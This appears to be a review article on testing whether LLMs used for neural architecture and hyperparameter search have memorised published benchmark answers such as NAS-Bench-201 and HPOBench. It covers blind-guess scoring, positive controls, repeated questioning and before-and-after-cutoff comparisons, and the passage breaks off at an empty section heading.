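# Has a language model memorised the answer to a search task? Contamination tests for LLM-driven architecture and design optimisation

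## How a language model searches for designs, and how the answer may already be in its training data

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text and code to predict how a text continues. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also used LLMs to solve design problems. The model proposes a design, a computer scores it, and the model receives the score and proposes another. Researchers now use LLM-driven search to design neural networks, training settings, circuits, materials and algorithms, and it often reaches a good design after a handful of trials.

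A language model may find a good design quickly because the problem was in its training data. Most of the problems researchers use to compare search methods are public, many with their answers, and an LLM's training text includes much of the public internet. Contamination is the presence of a test problem, its answer or its scores in a model's training data. Contamination tests try to establish whether a good design came from the search or from memorised training data.

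### The search loop

In a search task, a method has a fixed number of trials to propose candidate designs, get their scores and improve on them. In neural architecture search (NAS), the design is the structure of a neural network, including the number of layers, the operation each one performs and how they connect. Hyperparameter optimisation keeps that structure fixed and searches for the best training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the network) and the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random).

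Trials take a lot of computation in both cases, because the sure way to score a candidate is to train it. *LLMatic* (Nasir, Earle and colleagues, 2024) points out that a conventional architecture search typically tests and discards many thousands of networks. Evolutionary algorithms mutate and recombine the best designs so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate. Neither method starts with any knowledge of what makes a good network unless a person supplies it, whereas an LLM's training text includes papers, textbooks and code on that subject.

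*HapBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) lists three ways to use an LLM in the search: it can choose the starting points, narrow the space, or take over the part of the optimiser that predicts scores or selects candidates. The paper's own system consults the LLM once, before the search, and converts its predictions of where good settings lie into a weighting that an ordinary Bayesian optimiser uses throughout. The LLM receives no scores, so whatever it contributes comes from its training or from the task description.

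In the simplest arrangement, the LLM does all the searching. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?*, which presents a system called GENIUS built around GPT-4. A prompt describes the allowed designs and the goal. GPT-4 writes out a configuration, and a Python program finds its accuracy. GPT-4 then receives a new prompt with that accuracy and a request for a better configuration. Each search runs for ten rounds.

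One of their runs makes a convenient example. The task was to pick one of three building blocks for each of eight layers, which allows 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 networks, and to get the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. GPT-4's opening proposal scored 85.70%, which put it 6,221st out of 6,561. With that number in the prompt, the next proposal scored 92.62%. Then came 92.82% and 93.05%, the eighth-best network in the space. The next two slipped back to 92.95% and 92.46%, after which GPT-4 replied that there was no chance of improving further. (There was. The best network scores 93.13%.)

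### A public table with every answer in it

Zheng and colleagues could give exact ranks because other researchers had already trained all 6,561 networks and published the results. A table like this, which lists the score of every design in a fixed search space, is called a tabular benchmark. It lets a search look up scores instead of training each design. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) spent machine-years training 423,000 distinct architectures for *NAS-Bench-101* so that others could query each result in milliseconds. HPOBench is an equivalent for hyperparameter research, and Giroux and colleagues took 40 tasks from it.

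The tabular benchmark that turns up most often in work on LLMs is the one that Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, introduced. It fixes nearly everything about the network and leaves open only a small module, the cell, which the network repeats in three stacks of five. A cell has four nodes, each holding an intermediate version of the image, and every node receives a connection from each node before it, which makes six connections. Each connection carries one of five operations:

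- none, which cuts the connection;
- skip, which passes the data along unchanged;
- a 1×1 convolution, which recombines the values at each position of the image;
- a 3×3 convolution, which also draws on the neighbouring positions;
- 3×3 average pooling, which blurs.

Six connections with five options each give 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 cells. The table gives each cell's accuracy on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photograph, in 100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (120 classes from ImageNet, shrunk to 16×16 pixels). Anyone can download the scores or query them through a programming interface. Before LLMs entered the field, Dong and Yang warned of a similar problem, that researchers can fit a method to the best architecture because it is known.

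So the answer to this search task is public and six words long, but knowing it improves accuracy very little. Nasir and colleagues compared GENIUS and their own system, LLMatic, with random search, which picks cells at random and keeps the best. The figures are average test accuracies in per cent.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93.70 | 71.04 | 44.57 |
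| GENIUS | 93.79 | 70.91 | 44.96 |
| LLMatic | 94.26 | 71.62 | 45.87 |
| Best cell in the benchmark | 94.47 | 74.17 | 47.33 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between a cell found by chance and the best possible cell is 0.77 percentage points, or 77 of the 10,000 test images. On the other two datasets it is 3.13 and 2.76 points. The gap between the best design found and the best design possible is usually called regret. GENIUS beats random search by 0.09 points on CIFAR-10 and loses to it by 0.13 on CIFAR-100. On all three datasets, the difference between GENIUS and random search is smaller than the variation between runs of random search.

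These rows aren't directly comparable, because GENIUS scored ten cells per search and LLMatic scored up to 2,000. The random-search figures come from Dong and Yang, who searched only on CIFAR-10 and then looked up the winning cells' results on the other two datasets. Some of the larger gaps on those two datasets may therefore arise because the cells were chosen for CIFAR-10. Dong and Yang also list slightly lower maxima (94.37, 73.51 and 47.31), which narrows the margins further.

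Newer systems leave little room for improvement. *CoLLM-NAS* (Li, Lin and Wang, 2025) reports accuracies of 94.37, 73.44 and 46.79% after at most 100 cells per search, and the first figure, for CIFAR-10, equals the maximum to two decimals. When competing methods score this closely, a few tenths of a point decide the ranking. A model could gain that much by partly remembering a paper's remark about what the benchmark's strongest cells have in common, even if it had not memorised the table.

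### Four sources of a good result

If an LLM proposes one of the best cells in NAS-Bench-201, it may be reproducing that cell or its score from its training text, which is called answer recall.

General expertise, or knowledge of what usually works, differs from a memorised answer because it would be just as useful on an unpublished problem. Before building GENIUS, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the design principles of a good image-recognition network. It listed depth, width, skip connections, convolutions that need less computation, and normalisation. Textbooks list the same principles, and a competent engineer would also design by them.

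The answer may also come from the prompt. Whoever writes the task description chooses which operations to allow, which examples to show and which hints to include, and those choices can give the model a good part of the answer.

Feedback, meaning the scores of earlier candidates, is the last of the four and the only one that the search itself produces. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Searcher*, isolated its effect on NAS-Bench-201 by scrambling which score belonged to which architecture before showing the pairs to their model. Performance fell significantly, so the model had been benefiting from the true scores.

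Of the four, only answer recall depends on contamination, but contamination does not always lead to recall. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes test-set contamination as the inclusion of benchmark data in pretraining corpora. A corpus can contain a score table without the model retaining anything usable from it. Recall happens when the model does retain something and it shapes a proposal. Giroux and colleagues worry about "recall of the final benchmark answer rather than transferable expertise". That distinction matters to users because they run benchmarks to predict how a method will do on the next problem, one without a published answer. Expertise and the ability to use feedback carry over to that problem, as does a good prompt if the user can write one like it, but a remembered answer does not.

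These sources overlap. A dataset's name in the prompt gives the model information, but it may also cue the model to recall a memorised answer. A rule such as "prefer 3×3 convolutions" looks like expertise, but the model may have learned it from papers about the same benchmark. The model also needs some expertise to interpret a score.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate recall from knowledge of design principles. They sorted the NAS-Bench-201 cells by accuracy into ten equal groups, drew one cell from each, and asked Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to rank the ten without seeing any scores. They ran 40 trials on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Agreement with the true order averaged 0.89 and 0.90 on Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Li and colleagues grant that the model may have met some of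 these cells in training, but attribute the result to its grasp of design principles, because its written reasoning discusses operators and the flow of information and never cites a score.

There are two reasons to doubt that. The prompt names CIFAR-10 and prints the cells in the benchmark's distinctive notation, which gave the model enough information to recognise their source. A model's written reasoning is also weak evidence of what caused its output. Zheng and colleagues said they had no guarantee that GPT-4's account of its own design rules reflected what the model had done.

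Memorisation is not needed to explain the experiment's result either. The ten cells that Li and colleagues print range in accuracy from 94.37% down to 10.00%. The worst cell has no working path from input to output, so it can only guess. The model ordered 43 of the 45 pairs correctly. The number of 3×3 convolutions differs in 37 of the pairs, and in 35 of those the cell with more of them is more accurate, so someone with very little knowledge of image recognition could have come close to the model's score. But the model's top-ranked cell has exactly the accuracy that Li and colleagues list as the benchmark's maximum, so a model that had only memorised the best cell would also have ranked it first. With accuracies this far apart, either explanation predicts a tau of 0.9.

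### What there is to recall

"The answer" can mean at least three things, which differ in how easily a model could memorise them and in what they could be used for.

The smallest part of the answer that the training data may contain is the winning design. In NAS-Bench-201 this is a single line of text, and the literature repeatedly identifies the same few lines. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, three conventional methods (DrNAS, β-DARTS and Λ-DARTS) have identical accuracies to two decimal places on all three datasets, probably because they all find the same cell. A model would probably retain text that recurs this often. Remembering the design would give the search an excellent first proposal but wouldn't help it improve on that proposal.

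A score table is much more to memorise. One accuracy for each of NAS-Bench-201's 15,625 cells on each of three datasets makes 46,875 numbers. A model that remembered even approximate scores could compare any two cells, including mediocre ones, and could appear to learn from feedback while actually relying on those scores. Memorising tables is possible in principle. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports that Bordt and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular tabular datasets verbatim. But people paste those datasets into tutorials and code repositories, whereas researchers mostly get the NAS-Bench-201 scores through a large download and an interface, which probably leaves fewer plain-text copies for a model to learn from.

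A published solution method is the hardest to classify. A paper may describe the procedure that solved a problem, or supply its code, without printing the final design. Knowing the procedure is legitimate expertise if it works on new problems, but contamination if it consists of tricks that suit one benchmark, even though the model must still apply them to reach the answer. When the task is to write a program, there may be no distinction between method and answer, because the published code of the best solution is both.

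A test that detects one of these can miss the others. For example, a model might be unable to recite any scores but still reproduce the winning cell from memory.

### How the worry arose: GPT-4 in 2023

Zheng and colleagues stated the problem early, even though it cast doubt on their own respectable results with GENIUS. In five CIFAR-10 searches on NAS-Bench-201, GENIUS chose cells that ranked between 62nd and 279th on test accuracy, while the best of ten random draws would rank about 1,420th on average. On the full ImageNet dataset, in a space of roughly 7<sup>30</sup> networks, it found one with 77.8% accuracy, slightly above the 77.6% achieved by the best earlier method with similar computing requirements in their comparison.

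In their limitations section, they conceded that they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained or exactly when it ended. OpenAI had said that the great majority of it ended in September 2021, with a small amount of later material. NAS-Bench-201 had been public since January 2020. They wrote that GPT-4 might therefore have seen all the benchmarks and be searching "from memory". They noted that earlier studies had often found contamination to have a limited effect on scores, perhaps because so much training data is hard to memorise. They still called possible contamination a significant caveat and said they could not rule it out.

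The paper's appendix gives mixed evidence on memorisation. In the task with eight layers and three blocks, GPT-4's first proposals ranked from 496th to 6,221st of 6,561. In another task, which asked for the width of each of seven layers, they ranked from 4,707th to 15,178th of 16,384. If GPT-4 had been reciting a memorised winner, its first proposals would have ranked near the top. Later proposals in those tasks were much better, so feedback seems to have helped. The ImageNet result cannot come from a memorised score table either, because nobody could train all 7<sup>30</sup> candidate networks. However, many designs for small, efficient networks had been published, and GPT-4's training data surely included many of them.

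The runs on NAS-Bench-201 look different. The opening proposals on CIFAR-10 scored between 90.36 and 91.28% on the validation images, which guide the search, and the best cell scores about 91.6%. In two of the five runs no later proposal beat the opening one, and in all five the tenth proposal was worse than the first. One run opened at 91.28%, stayed near 91% for three more rounds, fell to 86.41% at the sixth proposal and ended at 86.33%. Zheng and colleagues reported this decline but could not explain why it happened when every prompt asked for improvement.

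A model that recalled a good cell from its training data would start with a strong design and then make aimless changes. So would a model that has expertise in designing cells but makes poor use of feedback. It would start with a sensible arrangement of 3×3 convolutions and skip connections, then propose worse ones when told to do better. A sequence of ten accuracies is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Zheng and colleagues suggested using private benchmarks, with problems kept off the open internet so that no model could have trained on them, and other researchers have since built some.

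Earlier systems had GPT-4 choose operations from a short menu, whereas current ones search open-ended code. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), one LLM agent, the planner, proposes up to eight architectures at a time, and another writes them as working programs. The planner then receives a leaderboard of the trained networks.

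## Asking the model for the answer before any search

The simplest way to find out what a model already knows about a search task is to give it the task description, ask for its single best design without allowing any trials, and score that design. The model has received no feedback, so any merit in the design comes from recall of the answer, general expertise or the prompt.

Many LLM-driven searches begin with such a guess, though nobody treats it as a test for memorisation. GPT-4's opening proposals in GENIUS were blind guesses. LLAMBO, a system that places an LLM inside Bayesian optimisation, also starts with blind guesses. According to *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025), the LLM proposes a starting configuration using only a description of the dataset, a description of the model to tune and a short instruction. When Giroux and colleagues started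 LLAMBO from five such proposals, it was markedly more efficient at small budgets than when they started it from random points. This result does not show why the guesses were good.

### Scoring a blind guess

Giroux and colleagues used the blind guess as a contamination check on HapBO, their own system. They scored each guess by the share of the available gain that it captured:

recovered share = (guess − average) / (optimum − average)

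All three terms are scores. The average is over every configuration in the grid, so it equals the expected score of a random pick. The optimum is the best score in the grid. A share of 0% means the answer scores the same as a random pick would on average, 100% means it matches the best score, and a negative share means it scores below the random average.

Without the subtraction, almost any guess looks good. Suppose the best setting for a classifier gives 80% accuracy and the average setting gives 76%. A guess that gives 78.4% has reached 98% of the best score, but a random pick would reach 95% of it on average. The guess gained 2.4 of the four points between the average and the best, so the recovered share is 60%. The logistic regression tasks in the HapBO paper produced these same two figures, 98% and 60%, on average.

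The recovered share also depends on the other settings in the grid. If the grid in the example had contained enough absurd settings to lower the average to 60%, the same guess's share would have been 92%. Recovered shares from different search spaces are therefore not strictly comparable, and it helps to know the guess's rank as well.

### What the models guessed

The 40 tasks from HPOBench, which Eggensperger and colleagues published in 2021, cover five kinds of machine-learning model, with eight tasks for each. Giroux and colleagues tested three of Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3.5-122B, the open-weight model that also supplied HapBO's predictions. The figures are average percentages.

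| Model to tune | Qwen: share of best score | Qwen: recovered | Claude Haiku: recovered | Claude Sonnet: recovered | Claude Opus: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98 | 60 | 63 | 69 | 75 |
| Random forest | 94 | 48 | 50 | 67 | 75 |
| XGBoost | 99 | 66 | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| Neural network | 96 | 68 | 74 | 80 | 80 |
| Support vector machine | 89 | 55 | 67 | 80 | 76 |
| All 40 tasks | | 60 | 65 | 74 | 76 |

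Without any trials, the models capture between about half and four-fifths of the available gain, so they clearly have some useful information about the task before the search starts. A model that had memorised the whole table and used it would score close to 100%, and none does. Opus beats Qwen by 16 points, but a stronger model probably has both more expertise and a better memory, so the ranking doesn't help to separate expertise from memory.

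Averages can also hide a few memorised answers. Qwen's 55% on support vector machines has a standard error of 16 points over eight tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 45 points between tasks. Some of those guesses must have been little better than random, and others may have hit the optimum exactly.

Exact hits would be much better evidence of recall than a high average. The XGBoost grid has four settings with 10, 10, 9 and 10 allowed values, or 9,000 configurations. Suppose general expertise could narrow these to 100 equally plausible candidates. An expert would then hit the optimum once in a hundred tasks, and the chance of three or more exact hits in eight tasks would be below 1 in 10,000. (This assumes that the optimum differs from task to task. If one conventional setting wins everywhere, expertise alone would find it every time.)

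Giroux and colleagues looked for recall in the models' reasoning instead. They flagged a case only if the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, both named the benchmark and stated its optimum. They collected 400 guesses, one per task from Qwen and three per task from each Claude model. None met both conditions, but they recorded three cases of partial recall, two from Opus and one from Sonnet.

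They also gave Qwen two problems from outside machine learning. One was to choose the electrode on a rat's motor cortex that evokes the strongest response in a given leg muscle. Qwen's recovered share over 16 such maps was −12%, which is worse than picking electrodes at random. The recordings are public, but Qwen evidently could not use them when given this description, and its general knowledge of the motor cortex led it to poor choices.

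The other was the design of a simulated solar power plant, where Qwen's guess recovered 98% of the gain and its reasoning contained no sign of recall. The guess could be a memorised answer, but the gain was measured from a low baseline, the score of an average design. Qwen's guess also reached 98% of the best score before that baseline was subtracted. For the two percentages to match this closely, even allowing for rounding, the average design must have scored at most about 40% of the best. Good designs were also easy to find, since random search came within 4% of HapBO's result by the end of its budget. A sensible engineer might have scored 98% on this task too, but there is no way to tell from a single problem.

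### A good first guess needs no memory

A guess made with no knowledge of the dataset can score close to the best result of a search. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, tested a different system, an LLM advisor, on eight public classification datasets. Like other systems of this kind, it scores a fixed default configuration before calling the LLM, in this case a random forest with 100 trees and a maximum depth of 16. The default averaged 88.7% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for the first pick of a random search and 90.1% for the best conventional method after 40 trials.

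Putting these figures into the HapBO formula gives (88.7 − 83.7) / (90.1 − 83.7), or a recovered share of 78%, slightly above Claude Opus on HPOBench. The comparison is rough, because the search spaces differ and 40 trials may not find the true optimum. But the default was the same for all eight datasets, so it can't reflect a memory of the best setting for each one. Within a budget of 12 trials, the LLM's own proposals improved on the default by 0.40 points in cross-validation (scoring on parts of the training data held back in turn) and by nothing on separate test data.

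The default failed on one dataset, `vehicle`, where it scored 73.5% on the test data and random search found a configuration that scored 82.4%. The LLM stayed near the default and ended at 73.3%. A model that remembered the best setting for `vehicle` and used it would have done better.

General expertise could therefore account for all the HPOBench shares in the table. Qwen's comments when it supplied HapBO's predictions are consistent with this. For one XGBoost task, it placed the best learning rate near 0.02 and the best tree depth near 8, similar to what many practitioners would try, and called this region the "standard sweet spot" for XGBoost.

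A recovered share of 60 or 76% is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the easiest one to run is a default configuration scored on the same 40 tasks. Another easy check is to score the setting proposed for each dataset on the other seven. If the scores don't fall, the model has used nothing specific to the dataset. If they do, the model may have remembered the right setting, or it may have reasoned properly from the number of records and the balance of classes in the description.

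Human experts could answer the same prompts for comparison, since they know the field but are very unlikely to have memorised 40 score tables. If a model beat them by a wide margin, that would be a reason to suspect memorisation, though the model might simply have read more. The cortical task shows why this comparison is useful. An expert supplied one sentence, saying that the top row and the two outer columns of electrodes usually work best. With that sentence in the prompt, HapBO needed less than half of the 12 trials to match the final level of ordinary Bayesian optimisation, whereas predictions from the LLM alone brought no improvement. However, Giroux and colleagues measured the sentence's effect on the search and did not score an expert's guess made before any search.

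The best baseline would be a set of matched unpublished tasks, with the same kinds of model, the same grid and similar datasets, but with scores that nobody has released. If a model's guesses recovered 76% on the public tasks and 75% on the unpublished ones, memory could explain little of the public result. The HapBO paper includes one unpublished benchmark, but uses it to compare search methods.

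### Would the test have caught a memorised answer?

Finding no recall in 400 guesses means little unless the same procedure can detect recall when it exists. A positive control checks this by running the procedure on an answer the model is known, or almost certain, to have memorised.

Giroux and colleagues used four standard functions for testing optimisation methods: Hartmann, Styblinski–Tang, Levy and Ackley. The location of each optimum is published. When the prompt named the function, Qwen recovered 100% in all four cases, and its reasoning trace named the function and stated the optimum. This shows that the model can store an optimum and report it, and that researchers can see it doing so in the trace.

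This control is much easier than the test, though. The optimum of a famous function is a short fact that appears in many texts (Ackley's is at the origin), while the best setting for an HPOBench task is one row among thousands in a data file. The procedure could succeed with the functions and still miss weaker memorisation.

The more serious difference is that the control named the function, while the prompts for the 40 tasks deliberately left out the names of HPOBench and the dataset. One prompt describes a software-defect-prediction task with about 2,000 records and about 20 numeric features, then lists the allowed values for each XGBoost setting. A model trained on the HPOBench tables might recognise the unusual list of tree depths (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 32, 50), but the test did not ask it to identify where the list came from.

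Qwen's results on the test functions depended on whether the prompt named the function. When the prompt gave a formula without a name, Qwen recognised only Ackley. It failed to recognise Hartmann, Styblinski–Tang and Levy, although it could state their optima exactly on request. Giroux and colleagues had altered the formulas and shifted the optima, which made recognition harder. They nevertheless conclude that the knowledge "surfaces only when explicitly requested", and the same could be true of knowledge of HPOBench.

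The null result therefore applies only to de-identified descriptions. HapBO's search used the same descriptions, so the result is a fair reason to doubt that HapBO did well by reciting HPOBench. It is much weaker evidence about whether Qwen or Claude has memorised HPOBench, and it does not apply to studies whose prompts name the dataset, such as the ranking experiment that told a Qwen model it was dealing with CIFAR-10. An experiment that named HPOBench and the dataset and asked for the best configuration is still missing, and it would take little compute.

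In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found no evidence of memorisation even though their prompts named the source. They tested seven models on PrimeVul, a public collection of security flaws in open-source C and C++ code. They gave each model a project's name, the identifier of a code change and the first half of the message describing the change, and asked for the whole message. They then repeated the test with functions instead of messages. Each model made 100 attempts at each task, and none produced a match, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as one.

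To check whether safety training was suppressing memorised text, Evertz and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on 1,000 full messages, and it still reproduced none of the originals. They also searched the web snapshots listed in the paper on GPT-3, a 2020 model, and found no pages from the repositories. This is some evidence that the text was absent from the training data, but the snapshots are too old to settle the matter for models released in 2024 and 2025. They did not run the same prompts on text that the models had certainly memorised, so it is unclear how sensitive the prompts were.

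*DeepResearch Arena* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong without such a control. The researchers gave eight models the first half of each of 100 research tasks from their benchmark and compared the output with the missing half. No output reached a similarity of 0.7, above which they would have counted it as a possible leak, and the highest average for any model was 0.148. They call this strong evidence that the benchmark is free of contamination.

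The test was almost certain to give this result. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tasks from seminar transcripts, so the four of the eight models that were older than it cannot have seen the wording. In the example that Wan and colleagues print, the model starts to carry out the task instead of completing the sentence, and a model that had memorised the text might have done the same. Running the prompts on a few famous passages would have revealed this problem.

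### Asking by name, and asking again

More persistent questioning can get a different answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 automatically questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real fault in open-source Python software. For each task, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out remembered details, and could change its wording, its strategy and the opening words of the other model's reply.

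All three models produced text that they could hardly have guessed. Gemini reproduced details of the task description and the human-written fix word for word from the task's identifier alone. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the original code, and GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a fragment of the description.

This method has the opposite risk of a false alarm, because GPT-5 had the correct fix and could have given parts of it away. OpenAI therefore had another model check every strong case for such leaks, and people reviewed the transcripts it published. OpenAI reports examples but no overall rate, so the study shows that some tasks were memorised, but not how many.

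Evertz and colleagues may have missed nothing by asking only once. SWE-bench is far more widely discussed than PrimeVul, so the models may have memorised SWE-bench and not PrimeVul. But a single fixed prompt cannot rule out memorised text that another prompt would bring out. Even 15 turns of questioning only find text that a model can be induced to write, whereas statistical methods examine its token probabilities for fainter signs of exposure.

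Reasoning traces can also reveal memorisation but can't rule it out. OpenAI found one such trace when GPT-5.2 solved a task whose hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software in question, had introduced the parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. That information must have come from outside the prompt.

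A trace without such a fact proves little, because a model can write down a remembered setting and justify it with textbook reasons. The HapBO rule is also strict, so a trace that gave the exact optimum of an HPOBench task without naming HPOBench would not count as full recall.

A model can recognise a problem without using a memorised answer. Qwen identified the Ackley function from every version of the unnamed formula, but its guesses followed the altered formula in the prompt rather than the textbook optimum. As Giroux and colleagues made the formula less accurate, Qwen's recovered share fell from 97% to 6% and then to −1%.

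## Comparing problems published before and after the model's training data ended

Questioning a model can miss an answer that it has memorised but does not write down. The timing test instead compares the model's results on problems published before and after its training data ended. A model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody had published when its developers collected the training data, so if it does much better on older problems than on equally hard newer ones, memorisation is a likely reason.

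For a search task, the test goes like this:

1. Choose a model and find its knowledge cutoff, the stated date at which the collection of its pretraining data ended.
2. Find out when the answer to each problem first became public, and sort the problems into an early and a late group. Leave out any that fall close to the cutoff.
3. Run the same search on every problem, with the same style of prompt, the same number of trials and no web access.
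4. Put the results on a common scale, such as regret or the recovered share.
5. Run a method that has no training data, such as random search, on the same problems.
6. Check whether the LLM's results fall more from the early group to the late group than the other method's results do.

### Which dates matter

A search task has at least two relevant publication dates. A model can learn what the data look like once the dataset comes out, and it can learn the answer once somebody publishes a good design or a table of scores, which may be years later.

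Three dates matter for this comparison: the model's knowledge cutoff, the end of its post-training and its release. Post-training is the stage after pretraining in which developers refine the model on selected examples and reward it for good answers. Developers seldom say when it ended, so outsiders have to assume it could have lasted until the release. If the model can browse the web, the date of the run also matters, because the model can look up whatever is online that day.

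| When the answer became public | What follows for a good result |
|---|---|
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The model may have memorised the answer in pretraining. |
| Between the cutoff and the model's release | Pretraining should not have included the answer, but post-training may have. |
| After the release | The model cannot have memorised the answer, unless the developer has updated it since. |
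| Any time before a run with web access | The model may have looked the answer up. |

If the dataset is older than the training cutoff but the first good design appeared after the model's release, the model can't have memorised that design, though it may have learned a lot about the data.

Unseen NAS, a collection of architecture-search tasks that appeared in 2024, shows why the dates need checking. It is called "Unseen" because contestants could not see the datasets in advance. Jeong and colleagues used seven of its tasks to test a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model released in 2026. By then the tasks had long been public, along with results for six conventional search methods, so the model could have been trained on them. Any protection against contamination therefore has to come from other measures, such as the decision to withhold each task's name and domain.

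The results are a little more informative than the dates. The system beat every published baseline in the comparison on three of the seven tasks, so it can't have copied one of those baselines there. On Language, for example, its error was 0.49%, compared with 2.08% for the best baseline. The best published method did better on the other four tasks. But on all seven, a model that remembered a decent published design could have used it as a starting point.

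The same tasks would have been a fair late group for the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Whether a problem is new to a model depends on when its training data ended, so the test needs newer problems for each generation of models.

### Post-training can include newer material

Problems published after a model's knowledge cutoff may still be contaminated, although many evaluations treat them all as clean. Huang (2026) explains why in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*. Huang's agent, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 30 out of 30 in each of five runs on the theory problems from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. The model's stated cutoff is January 2025 and the exam took place on 21 July 2025, but Google released the model on 19 February 2026, seven months after the exam.

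The term "knowledge cutoff" has no public definition. Huang argues that most people take it to mean the last day of collecting pretraining data. Because pretraining is so expensive, developers commonly build several released models on one pretrained model and post-train each separately. They could add newer problems during post-training without making the stated cutoff false, so the risk of contamination lasts until the model's release.

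This doesn't show that Google trained the model on the exam. On each of two linked sub-problems, five of the model's 20 first attempts had the wrong sign, and the agent corrected them only by comparing attempts. A model that had memorised the official solution would probably have made that mistake less often. However, as of February 2026 the solutions were available on an unofficial site, though the organisers had not posted them on the official one, so a problem's official page can't be relied on to show when its answer became public.

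Search tasks may be especially exposed to this risk. Post-training by reinforcement learning needs problems that can be scored automatically, and a tabular benchmark can return a score in milliseconds. That makes such benchmarks convenient training material, though their convenience is not evidence that any developer has used them.

The obvious precaution is to use only problems published after the model's release. *ResearchBench* (2025), which tests whether models can find and rank scientific hypotheses, lists a training cutoff of October 2023 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, with release dates of May 2024 and July 2024 respectively. It used the earliest available versions of closed models, repeated all three of its tasks on papers published after July 2024, and reports stable results. For these two models, using only those later papers avoids contamination from post-training as well as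 pretraining.

### Separating memory from difficulty

Even with the right dates, newer problems may be harder or easier than older ones. The raw gap between the groups mixes that change with any effect of memorisation. A comparison method that cannot have memorised anything helps to separate them:

estimated memory effect = (LLM early − LLM late) − (comparison early − comparison late)

The terms are average scores, and higher is better. A positive result means that the LLM's score fell more on the newer problems than the change in difficulty would explain.

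An older example shows the arithmetic for a classification task, in which the model gives one answer per item and gets no feedback, unlike in a search task. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested models on sorting research papers into subject areas in *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs*. They compared a standard dataset, ogbn-arxiv, with arxiv-2023, a set of computer-science papers from 2023. The LLM was Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data run to September 2022. The comparison methods included a graph convolutional network (GCN), a neural network that learns to classify each paper from its features and citation links. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

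| Method | ogbn-arxiv | arxiv-2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 69.90 | 65.33 | −4.57 |
| GraphCL | 67.87 | 66.82 | −1.05 |
| Graphormer | 71.99 | 69.08 | −2.91 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, text of the paper only | 55.24 | 57.70 | +2.46 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, with papers up to two citation links away | 65.90 | 63.02 | −2.88 |

With only the text of the paper, the estimate is (55.24 − 57.70) − (69.90 − 65.33) = −7.03 points. LLaMA did better relative to the GCN on papers it could not have seen, the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

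The result for the version with neighbouring papers is less clear. Its accuracy fell by 2.88 points, which might look like contamination without a comparison. The estimate is −1.69 against the GCN, −0.03 against Graphormer and +1.83 against GraphCL. Wang and colleagues conclude that any leakage had a minimal effect. The estimates are consistent with that, but a comparison with only one method could have given a negative or a positive estimate, depending on the method.

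The correction also assumes that a change in difficulty affects both methods equally. The GCN learns from labelled papers in each dataset, so fewer or less useful labels in the newer dataset would reduce its accuracy but not that of LLaMA, which was used without further training. Search tasks are better suited to this correction because random search and Bayesian optimisation can explore the same designs as the LLM, scored in the same way.

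### Using other models as the comparison

When no memory-free method can do the task, a model with a later cutoff can serve as the comparison, because it could have seen both the earlier and the later problems. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*. They gave models an execution path, which is the sequence of statements a program runs for a given input, and asked for an input that would produce it. The Python programs came from solutions to exercises on LeetCode, a programming practice site.

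The training data for OpenAI's o3-mini ends in October 2023, and the exercises run to April 2024. The model solved 52.8% of the paths from before the cutoff and 46.9% of those from after it. But the later paths were longer, averaging 289 statements compared with 220, and longer paths are generally harder.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked at four models that they describe as having later cutoffs. The ratio of accuracy on later exercises to accuracy on earlier ones was 0.76 for o4-mini, 0.86 for gpt-oss-120b, 0.91 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.00 for Qwen3-thinking. These ratios average 0.88, close to o3-mini's 0.89. If memorisation had caused o3-mini's drop, its accuracy should have fallen further than that of models that could have seen all the exercises.

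That supports their view that longer paths explain the drop, but the late group contains only about 64 of the 509 paths, judging by the reported accuracies. An accuracy near 50% on 64 paths has a standard error of about six percentage points, which is as large as o3-mini's whole drop. Older exercises have also had more time to spread across the web, so even the comparison models may have memorised the early group better.

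### Sorting by difficulty

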